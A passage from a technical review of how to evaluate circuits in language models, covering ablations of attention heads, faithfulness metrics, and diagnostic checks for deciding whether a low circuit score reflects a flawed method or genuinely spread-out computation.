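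Gao and Gao measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one, in nats. For single-token labels, this equals the logit difference. On one set of prompts with twelve examples each, the average margin was 0.68 nats. A margin of that size makes the right label about twice as probable as the other.

About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence into the vector at its label token, which then holds both the label and the class. At the final arrow, about 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose class matches the new sentence and collect them. Later heads and MLPs turn the result into logits. Unless an earlier signal indicates that some label has occurred twice, the readers mostly attend to the start of the prompt. About two dozen "brake" heads counteract the model's tendency to favor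 the most recent label.

Some steps are concentrated in relatively few heads. Two heads account for 40% of the effect of switching the new sentence to the other class, and 16 heads detect repeated labels. Reporting a single circuit size for the whole behavior would hide this difference between steps.

### Heads that matter only together

Mean-ablating one head at a time makes the readers and brakes look unimportant. Removing a single head in Qwen worsened performance by at most 0.14 nats, and the head with that largest effect was one of the two that report the new sentence's class. Removing any one reader worsened performance by no more than 0.09 nats. Removing heads in groups gave very different results.

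| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss from removing one head | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Largest gain from removing one head | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Removing 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| Removing 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Removing 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| Removing 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

Gao and Gao drew the random heads from the same layers and tested each group on new prompts, so selection bias doesn't explain the large group effects.

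In Qwen, the group effects could be simple sums. Removing the 20 readers together causes an average drop of 0.037 nats per head, well below the largest drop from removing a single head. In Llama, the brakes probably interact. Their group effect averages 0.08 nats per brake, but only 17 of the 288 heads tested changed the margin by more than 0.03 in either direction. For the single effects to add up to 1.90, nearly all 17 would have to be brakes with effects close to the maximum of 0.12. More likely, some brakes partly compensate for the removal of others, so removing one alone understates its effect.

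Group tests also have a detection limit. With six examples instead of twelve, Llama's margin was only 0.40, and removing the same 20 readers had no detectable effect.

A group can also look unimportant when tested as a whole because its members oppose one another. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads in three Pythia models that infer a numerical rule from four examples. Some heads, called writers (a different role from Qwen's writers), support the right answer, and others, called cancellers, suppress it. In the smallest model, zeroing eight writers on one task lowered the margin by 0.25 nats, and zeroing six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing all 14 together changed it by 0.00.

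The exact cancellation depends partly on the ablation method, because mean-ablating the same 14 heads lowered the margin by 0.17. But the two groups had opposite effects in all six combinations of model and task, and under zero ablation the combined effect was always within 0.09 nats of the sum. Sorting heads by sign before removing them together is therefore essential, and ranking them by effect size is no substitute. With counts combined across the three models, the top 20 heads by effect size included 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers on one type of rule, and 16 of 27 writers but only 1 of 13 cancellers on the other. The signs also apply only to a particular task, since one group of cancellers supported the right answer when the smallest model had to supply antonyms.

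It is also hard to find a fair control for a large population of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares removing a model's five strongest induction heads, which copy repeated sequences, with removing a whole community of connected heads. Removing the five heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from copying. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing the community destroyed 97.1%, but the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, so a random control group from the same layers had to overlap with it. One such control shared 222 heads with the community, and removing it destroyed 90.5%. Removing a control drawn only from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%, but that control couldn't match the community's layers. Because of the overlap in the first control and the layer mismatch in the second, neither settles how much the exact choice of heads matters.

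### How many heads an answer needs

Gao and Gao argue that the model has to use many heads because each one can write only a little. For head i, they show that

direct contribution ≤ mᵢ × ‖WᵢΔv‖ × ‖w‖ / ρ

Here mᵢ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the labels, and WᵢΔv is the difference between what the head writes for one label and what it writes for the other. The vector w is the direction that separates the two labels' logits, and ρ is the size of the final vector, which the model divides by ρ before computing logits. If the heads' direct contributions produce a margin M and none exceeds β, the number of contributing heads is at least M/β, rounded up.

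No head in Qwen directly wrote more than 0.2 nats, so the margin of 0.68 nats could come from as few as four heads. Four could also account for the 1.33 nats by which the margin moves when the new sentence switches class, because each head can go from +0.2 to −0.2, a change of 0.4. In practice, 14 heads carry half of the switch and 46 carry 80%.

So the bound rules out a single responsible head but is far from explaining why there are 90 readers. Its 0.2 limit comes from what heads were observed to write, so it doesn't explain why training didn't make a few of them stronger. The bound also covers only what heads write directly to the output. Attention in layers 21 to 29, where most readers are, directly contributes 0.14 of the 0.68 nats, while attention in the last six layers contributes 0.66 and the late MLPs subtract 0.11. Most of what the readers collect reaches the answer through later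 components, which could in principle amplify a weak signal from a few readers.

Comparisons between model sizes give the idea some support. The largest single reader accounted for 22% of the margin in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 15% in one with 8 billion. The number of readers rose from 70 to 103, which Gao and Gao interpret as a sign that the work is spread over more heads in the larger model. But they tested 288 heads in the small model and 640 in the large one, so the share of tested heads that were readers fell from 24% to 16%.

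### Making three readers do the work of twenty

If the readers differed only in strength, a few amplified ones should be able to replace the rest. Gao and Gao tried this by doubling the outputs of three readers, which raised the margin by 0.40 nats on rare-word labels and 0.25 on symbols, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 for three random heads.

They then removed the other 17 readers in the tested group, which reduced performance by 0.89 and 0.50 nats. If amplification had kept working at the same rate, multiplying the three outputs by four would have added 1.20 and 0.75 nats, more than enough to make up for the drop. It added only 0.43 and 0.06. Multiplying by eight made things worse.

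Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack, and they leave open why training spread the work this way. Their conclusion seems to conflict with their earlier claim that a lack of signal in single heads plays no part. Another possible explanation is that later layers can't use outputs four times their normal size. The finding that multiplying by eight lowered the margin even with all the other readers in place supports this. Doubling ten readers while removing the other ten would be a better test, because it would stay within the range where amplification worked.

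### Where zero is on the faithfulness scale

To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept a named set of heads at the final arrow and replaced the output of every other head there. They started with 67 heads, then added 12 that single-head screens had picked out. The table shows the results under resample ablation, with replacement values from another prompt that uses the same two labels. The intact margins are 0.55 nats for symbols and 1.14 for rare words. "Raw" is the remaining margin divided by the intact one. "From floor" is calculated with the normalized formula used by Arora and colleagues, among others, with the no-heads model as 0%.

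| Heads kept at the arrow | Symbols: change in margin | Raw | From floor | Rare words: change in margin | Raw | From floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.69 | −25% | 0% | −0.95 | 17% | 0% |
| Random set, about 79 | −0.65 | −18% | 6% | −0.98 | 14% | −3% |
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | 49% | 59% | −0.47 | 59% | 51% |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | 262% | 229% | +1.26 | 211% | 233% |

The percentages are calculated from the published changes. The 79 heads seem to do better on rare words than on symbols by the raw score, but the other score reverses that order. Gao and Gao summarize the circuit as keeping about 60% for both, which matches only the higher of the two figures for each.

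The two scales disagree because the floors lie on opposite sides of zero. If every head at the arrow takes its output from one other prompt, the model gives that prompt's answer. That answer is the right label about half the time, so the floor should be close to 0 nats if the prompts are balanced. The actual floors are −0.14 and +0.19, which may be chance. Choosing replacement prompts so that exactly half have the same answer as the original would bring the two scores closer together.

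Until then, the floor is the better zero point, because random sets score close to 0% on both kinds of label when scores are measured from it. But the difference between 49% and 59% is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the symbol shortfall runs from 0.09 to 0.50 nats, which is consistent with any raw score from 9% to 84%.

### A score above 200%

The 189-head circuit came from a later experiment in which the labels were ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food". Screens on those prompts added 110 heads. The new margins are 1.44 and 2.40, which put every version of the score above 200%. One passage in the study gives the results as +0.89 and +1.26 without making clear whether these are margins or changes in the margin, but the appendix describes them as amounts above the intact model. If they were margins, the raw scores would be 162% and 111%.

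Removing heads one at a time also does not show the combined effect of the added heads. Gao and Gao found that each one barely matters individually on symbol prompts, but adding all 110 to the circuit raised its margin by 1.17 nats, more than twice the intact model's margin.

Gao and Gao call this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the heads outside it in those layers doesn't hurt. On rare words, removing them raised the margin by 0.99 nats for layers 20 to 27 and by 0.65 nats for layers 28 to 35. This is good evidence that the circuit omits few helpful heads from those layers, but it also means that the circuit omits many opposing ones. The selection method probably contributed to this, since the largest screen was for heads whose removal lowers the margin.

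Mueller and colleagues distinguish between collecting what helps performance and matching the model. The circuit does the first but falls far short of the second. On symbols, its margin differs from the intact model's by 0.89 nats, which is more than the 0.69 nats for a model with no heads of its own at the arrow. The 79-head circuit is the closest of the three, at 0.28 nats.

A removal test would not have exposed the problem. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the same 189 heads had a faithfulness of 172% on symbols and 229% on rare words, measured from the floor. Removing them lowered the margin by 0.61 and 1.00 nats, almost exactly as much as removing every head (0.60 and 1.00), so removal completeness is −2% and 0%, close to the ideal. The faithfulness estimates are noisy, and their intervals include 100%. Still, this combination is expected if the leftover heads push against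 the answer only while the main heads are active. If they always pushed against it, removing the circuit would have lowered the margin below the floor.

The score also depends on the labels. For prompts with ordinary words as labels, Gao and Gao compared each prompt with a copy that had the two labels swapped, which isolated the part of the margin that follows the examples. The same 189 heads recovered about 95% of that part under resample ablation. Most of the heads were chosen using these prompts, so it isn't surprising that the circuit fits them best.

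### Replacement values from the wrong text

Gao and Gao also replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text. The named circuit, a random set of heads of the same size, and a model with no heads then scored within 0.09 nats of one another on both kinds of label. On symbols, the random heads did slightly better than the named ones. Taken at face value, this would mean the named heads explain nothing.

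Averages over ordinary text were 2.5 times further from a head's usual output than averages over the study's own prompts. Replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with the ordinary-text averages probably gave the late layers a vector unlike any they normally receive. Geng and colleagues found that such distortion can make the worse of two circuits score higher on a test. Here it was severe enough that the test couldn't rank circuits at all. The scores for random heads and no heads reveal the problem, because a low circuit score by itself could also mean that the search had failed.

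Even prompts from the same task can be wrong replacements. The data file stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and the first version of the resample test took its values from the next row. For symbol prompts, that row contained the same sentences with the same classes, so the "removed" heads still carried the information the test was supposed to remove. As a result, the 79-head circuit appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats. With properly matched prompts it was 0.28 nats worse than the intact model, which lowers its raw score from 189% to 49%. Gao and Gao found and reported this mistake themselves.

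### What the tests leave out

Gao and Gao say that their circuit isn't minimal in the usual sense. No single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model, and they did not run Wang and colleagues' conditional test, which removes other heads first. Instead, they describe each population by the direction it reads or writes and compare that direction with random ones. This is a reasonable way to describe what a population does, but it doesn't show whether all 189 heads belong in the circuit.

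It would be hard to draw a boundary around the circuit in the early layers. Of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats when removed alone. Removing all the heads in these layers that were outside the 79-head circuit lowered the margin by 0.16 nats on symbols and 0.29 on rare words. Gao and Gao treat these remaining heads as a diffuse background that prepares the input, rather than as parts they could name.

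The faithfulness scores also cover only the last step, because the test replaces heads only at the final arrow. In a twelve-example prompt of 149 tokens, every head still runs normally at the other 148 positions. The writers act at the label tokens, so the test never removes their contribution, and a circuit that left out every writer could still score well. The evidence for the writers comes from separate patching experiments, in which the top twenty together accounted for 64% to 92% of the effect and no single head accounted for more than 5%. Removing six named writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. A test that replaced the other heads at every position would include this step, and the circuit would probably score lower on it.

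## Deciding whether a low score means a failed method or spread computation

Researchers sometimes attribute a low score to the model rather than to the method. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) studies language models that accept speech, using tasks in which the audio and the text disagree. Audio circuits were generally less faithful than text circuits of the same size, and the paper suggests that audio processing is therefore more distributed. That may be right, but audio circuits would also score lower if the search ranked audio components less accurately, or if replacing audio activations did more damage to the rest of the model.

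In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that five models use to rate texts on five tasks, such as guessing the number of stars in a Yelp review. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges in a corrupted run recovered nearly all of the rating signal. But recovery stayed near zero for Gemma 3 12B on Yelp and on RewardBench, a test of judging chatbot answers.

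Feldhus and colleagues attribute those two failures to entanglement, meaning that the components used for judging also serve other abilities. Zeroing this model's core judging components cut its accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while zeroing a random set of the same size cut it to 56%. But they identified that core from three other tasks, on which small circuits in the same model recovered nearly everything. Entanglement alone therefore doesn't explain why only two tasks failed. On those two, the circuits did about as badly as random edges, so the search may have ranked the wrong edges highest.

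A low score for a small circuit has five likely explanations, and several can apply at once:

- Poor search: a better circuit of the same size exists, but the method missed it.
- Unsuitable ablation: the circuit has the right components, but the replacement values stop them from working normally.
- Wrong unit: the behavior needs few components if the researcher divides the model differently.
- Mixed tasks: the prompts call on several mechanisms, each of which may be small.
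- Real spread: no small set of components carries most of the behavior, in any unit tried.

### Eight checks and what each explanation predicts

| Check | Poor search | Unsuitable ablation | Wrong unit | Mixed tasks | Real spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the pipeline on a model with a known circuit | misses the circuit | the known circuit itself scores low | passes | passes | passes |
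| 2. Score random circuits of the same size | little better than random | circuit, random sets and empty set score alike | better than random | better than random | better than random if parts are unequal, the same if equal |
| 3. Change the replacement value | stays low | rises sharply while random circuits stay low | stays low | stays low | stays low or rises somewhat |
| 4. Compare search methods at equal size | one does much better | all low, in an order that depends on the ablation | all low | all low | all low and close together |
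| 5. Change the unit | no consistent change | no consistent change | a much smaller circuit reaches the same score | little change | many components in every unit |
| 6. Split the prompts and inspect each score | low in every group | depends on the replacement prompt | low in every group | high on some prompts, near 0 on others; a small circuit for each group | low on most prompts; splitting doesn't help |
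| 7. Compare joint removal with summed single removals | both losses small, because the main components are elsewhere | the comparison changes with the ablation | no clear prediction | about equal on average | about equal if parts add up; joint loss larger if they are redundant |
| 8. Repeat on fresh prompts | score and components may both change | low again | low again | changes with the mix of prompts | same score, different small components |

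Testing the ablation on a known circuit before comparing units saves work, because the comparison is of little use if even that circuit gets a low score. Spread computation is the explanation left once the researcher has ruled out the others, so the case for it is only as strong as the tests of those alternatives.

### Checking the pipeline first

On a model with a known circuit, such as one from InterpBench, a low score suggests that the method failed, but the reference circuit also needs checking. Geng and colleagues found that copying an InterpBench circuit's listed edges into an edge-level test can drop signals that the benchmark's own test preserves. They instead kept every outgoing edge of each component and confirmed that the converted circuit gave the original outputs.

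Passing this check is fairly weak evidence. On one of the ten InterpBench models tested, faithfulness never ranked an edited circuit above the known one, but it misranked 4.5% to 18.2% of pairs in which both circuits were edited, depending on the ablation. Those pairs matter more because a search mostly has to choose between imperfect circuits. The known circuits are also small, so a pipeline could find them and still do badly on a behavior spread across many mechanisms.

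A researcher can distinguish a bad ranking from a bad ablation by scoring random sets and the empty set alongside the circuit. In the in-context learning study, the circuit, random heads and no heads scored alike when the removed heads' outputs were replaced with averages from ordinary text, which suggested that the ablation was at fault. If the circuit matches random sets under every replacement, either the search has failed or the parts matter about equally, and the researcher can find out which only by running a better search or removing parts one at a time.

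Comparing search methods can be enough to change the verdict. On hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations had a CMD of 0.37, where lower is better. Arora and colleagues got 0.15 on the same task with RelP, a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it computes gradients. Someone who had only the 0.37 could easily have attributed the shortfall to the model, when it was mostly due to the search method. On the easier science questions, RelP also scored 0.15 but plain EAP did better at 0.11, so one method isn't enough even if it is usually the best.

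### Changing the unit

Arora and colleagues tested whether the choice of unit was the problem by changing how they divided up the model while keeping the model, the subject–verb agreement task and the mean ablation fixed. Circuit size differed a hundredfold between neurons and the individual numbers in an MLP's output. They attribute this to the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so encourages each neuron to have its own role. Nothing similar encourages a separate role for each number in the output vector.

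They also compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features at a time. With integrated gradients, the usual search method, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of features. With RelP, the method they used to find their 200-neuron circuit, the gap closed. So part of the features' apparent advantage came from the search method. A researcher who changes the unit should try at least two search methods with each unit.

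The main result held in Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, and in Llama with zero ablation. The counts are still not fully comparable, because an autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly and the test allowed the leftover error into the circuit as a component. One such component can contain whatever the features missed.

Even a circuit of 200 neurons can look large when measured in neuron-to-neuron edges. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges for a faithfulness above 80%.

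A better unit can make components easier to read without reducing their number. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) judges neurons by what they add to the output instead of by what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated contexts: when the text is about the Gospel writer, and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

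Making the model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but readable. In a case like this, any small circuit would score low, even though neurons may well be the right unit of analysis.

### Splitting the prompts

Mixed prompts don't always produce a low score. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) mixed two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. All the circuits kept 5% of the model's edges.

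| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit seems to be a union of two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. A model of this size has about a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has plenty of room for both mechanisms. Mixing should lower the score only when the circuit is too small to hold every mechanism, so only the small sizes should need to be split by task.

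Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They built 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first box in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might contain the other or the two might partly overlap.

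By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits for common and rare words were largely interchangeable, and it also found broad transfer across word frequencies for subject–verb agreement. Vocabulary seems to matter less than where the relevant information sits or how many items the model must track, so it is better to split on those two factors first.

If there is no obvious way to split the prompts, a researcher can cluster them. For each prompt, Rai and colleagues recorded the edges that made up 99% of total attribution, then grouped prompts with similar edges. In mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Within tasks, the clusters' circuits clearly separated the variants in four of the seven pairs that had failed both ways, and separated them less clearly in a fifth.

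Random groups of prompts showed such a boundary for two of the seven pairs, so a random split is an essential control. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting at random. Clustering can therefore reveal a sharp difference between mechanisms, but a failure to find clusters doesn't rule out a subtle difference.

### Individual prompts and worst cases

A circuit can match the model on average over a set of prompts and still fail on some of them. Chen and colleagues write that a circuit faithful on a set of prompts is also faithful on any subset. This is true if faithfulness means matching the model on every prompt, but not if it means matching on average.

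*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked directly at the worst cases for the published IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation circuits. For each task, the study combined every one of 1,000 original prompts with every one of 1,000 replacement prompts, which gave a million KL divergences per circuit.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
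| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. The study suggests that components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst cases shared one replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict that word even when the original prompt did not contain it.

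It is useful to sort the worst cases by original prompt and by replacement prompt. If they share a feature of the original prompt, the circuit probably lacks a mechanism for it, but if they share a replacement prompt, the ablation is a likelier cause. For Greater-Than, the ten worst cases paired a late year with a very early one, which makes the two sets of valid answers as different as possible. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten.

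The mean divergence on IOI, 5.15, is also very high. It means, roughly, that the circuit gives the tokens the model favors about 170 times less probability than the model does. Much of this may come from a harsh ablation, because the study let replacement prompts differ in place and object as well as names. The worst-case method doesn't depend on that choice, and a rough version needs only 59 randomly sampled cases. The largest divergence among them is above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability.

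A circuit's score on a single prompt is weak evidence. Wu and colleagues point out that the score can rise and fall repeatedly as a circuit grows, because a very incomplete circuit may match the model on one prompt by coincidence. A pattern across many related prompts is better evidence of a separate mechanism.

### Joint removals and fresh prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mouse experiment that shows what removing components together can reveal. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a motor area in each half of its brain holds the plan. When researchers briefly silenced one of these areas, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Either area could restore the other, which no test on one area alone would have established.

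In a language model, the comparison also needs prompts that weren't used in the search. Selection bias inflates the sum of the single effects on the search prompts, so the joint loss looks too small by comparison, as it would if the components were parts of an AND gate.

Repeating the search on a new sample of prompts is a separate test. If a behavior is spread across many small parts, the new search should give a similar score and select the same largest components, while the smallest ones change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping only the edges that most runs select. That gives a stable core, but for a spread behavior it may discard hundreds of real contributors that narrowly missed selection in some runs. The core's score should therefore be reported with the score of a full circuit from one run.

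### What hypothesis tests would report

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria for circuits into statistical tests. Three are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts (in their experiments, between 40% and 60%).
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
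- Minimality: removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing a random edge that the tester has just added.

Two of the tests are more flexible. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than random circuits, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing random ones.

Suppose a circuit includes 99 of the 100 varying components (mean 0.04 logits, standard deviation 0.08) in the earlier model of a spread mechanism. The missing component is harmful on about 31% of prompts, and the circuit outscores the full model only on those. With enough prompts, the equivalence test would reject this circuit even though it is 99% faithful.

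A 20-component circuit would also fail the independence test, because the scores from the other 80 components still have a correlation of about 0.89 with the model's scores. But if every component contributed exactly 0.04 on every prompt, the other 80 would give a constant score, which has no relationship to the model's scores. The circuit would then pass the test, even though 80% of the behavior remains after the circuit is removed.

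The minimality test assumes that a randomly added edge is useless. If every edge in the model contributes a little to the behavior, that assumption is false, and the test would classify every edge as unnecessary. Useful edges are more likely to pass when they are numerous but still a small part of the model. If they contribute equally, real members of the circuit should pass at Shi and colleagues' 90% threshold as long as fewer than about one in five random additions is useful. In such cases, the test works better than a fixed 1% rule.

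For sufficiency, they used 100 random circuits and the same 90% threshold, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. A circuit of equal parts would beat about half. The top 24 components in the unequal-parts model would almost certainly pass, although they account for only half of the behavior. Passing shows that the ranking is better than random selection, but it doesn't rule out a better small circuit.

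The circuits in the two compiled models passed all three strict tests, but the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Failing these tests is not a sign of spread computation, since both circuits were much more faithful than random ones, even random ones with 90% of the model's edges. About 20% of the IOI edges and half of the Greater-Than edges could also be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

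The results of the removal tests depended on the type of ablation. Removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the ablation used matched replacement prompts, but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues also didn't study how often the strict tests fail to reject a bad circuit. With too few prompts, a spread mechanism could pass the equivalence or independence test just because the test was too weak to reject it.

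### Is the spread really in the model?

Some researchers think much of the apparent complexity in networks comes from the tools used to study them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, argues that a network's own mechanisms are its interpretable building blocks, and that researchers misread the best-known examples of neurons with unrelated roles. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this on a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that clearly mattered more than the rest.

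The opposing case is that the number of components needed stays large whatever unit is used to count them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, reports tests on 23 models that allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of conventional models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

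Both results can be true, because one concerns the share of neurons and the other the number. Neither result gives the size of a circuit. Predicting a token of ordinary text draws on grammar, topic and much else at once, so 286,000 neurons is not an estimate for any single behavior. The numbers also depend on the 2.9% limit, and a looser limit would make them smaller.

The view that spread is an artifact of the units tested is right in some cases. For example, testing only MLP outputs on subject–verb agreement would greatly overstate the spread. But Cammarata mainly claims that neurons are readable, and a behavior can depend on thousands of readable neurons. Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B is probably such a case, and it is reasonable to treat its spread as real until someone finds a unit that gives a small circuit.

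A third view is that the question "is this behavior spread?" is incomplete until someone specifies the ablation, just as a faithfulness score is. Hu and colleagues come close to this view, and their claims imply it if taken strictly. They start from the principle that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it, and they add that the unit of explanation is itself a hypothesis to test.

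This is correct, but it doesn't make every answer arbitrary. If mean, resample and optimal ablation all give slowly rising curves, the conclusion doesn't depend on which one a researcher prefers. If one gives 80% for a small circuit and the others give 20%, the answer for that behavior depends on the ablation. Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays stable across conditions, and the number of components may be stable even when their identities are not.

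### From a 30% score to a verdict

Suppose a researcher studies how a model with three billion parameters completes "The currency of Japan is the" with "yen". The circuit consists of MLP neurons, and every attention head runs normally throughout. The average logit difference is 5.0 in the full model, 1.0 with all 229,000 neurons mean-ablated, and 2.2 with the top 500 neurons kept. Faithfulness is (2.2 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0), or 30%. The researcher then runs the eight checks, with these invented results:

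| Check | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit | scores 98%, and the search finds it | the pipeline can find a small circuit |
| Random neurons | 20 sets from the same layers score −1% to 3% | the ranking has found something |
| Replacement value | 26% with matched prompts, 37% with optimal ablation; random sets stay below 4% | replacement values explain a little |
| Search methods | 24%, 30% and 42% at 500 neurons | the first search was partly at fault; continue with the 42% circuit |
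| Unit | 500 learned features score 40% | no better unit so far |
| Prompts | separate circuits for two wordings score 43% and 45%; circuits for random halves score 42% | the wordings share most of the mechanism |
| Joint removal | costs 1.6 logits; single removals add up to 1.7 | contributions nearly add up |
| Fresh prompts | 41%; a new search keeps 310 of the 500 neurons, which score 37% alone | a stable core and a changing tail |

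The better circuit scores 48% under optimal ablation. The search therefore accounts for 12 of the 70 points missing at the start, and the replacement values for perhaps 6. The other 52 are probably missing because the computation really is spread across many neurons.

The joint removal is the strongest evidence for that verdict. Removing the 500 neurons together reduces the behavior by 40%, leaving 60%. Adding the 42% faithfulness gives 102%, close to the 100% expected if contributions add up. If they do, the best set of 500 is the neurons with the largest individual effects, and no search can find a better set. The remaining doubt is whether the search estimated those effects well, which the researcher can check by ablating a few hundred randomly chosen lower-ranked neurons one at a time.

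Suppose that larger circuits follow the same pattern, with 1,000 neurons recovering 50%, 2,000 recovering 58%, 4,000 recovering 66% and 8,000 recovering 75%. Each doubling adds 8 or 9 points, much as in the unequal-parts model. If the trend continued, 85% would take about 18,000 neurons.

A different result at one check would have changed the verdict. If the two wordings had scored 85% with separate circuits while random halves stayed at 42%, the problem would have been mixed tasks. If 500 learned features had scored 90%, the problem would have been the choice of unit.

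A short report of this case could read: "With all attention heads intact, 500 of 229,000 MLP neurons recover 42% of the logit difference under mean ablation (full model 5.0, fully ablated 1.0, circuit 2.7). Random sets recover at most 3%. Optimal ablation gives 48%, and 8,000 neurons give 75%. Contributions are nearly additive, and neither learned features nor a split by wording gave a much better circuit." The report should also include the two weaker searches, because the gap between 24% and 42% shows how much the score depended on the method.
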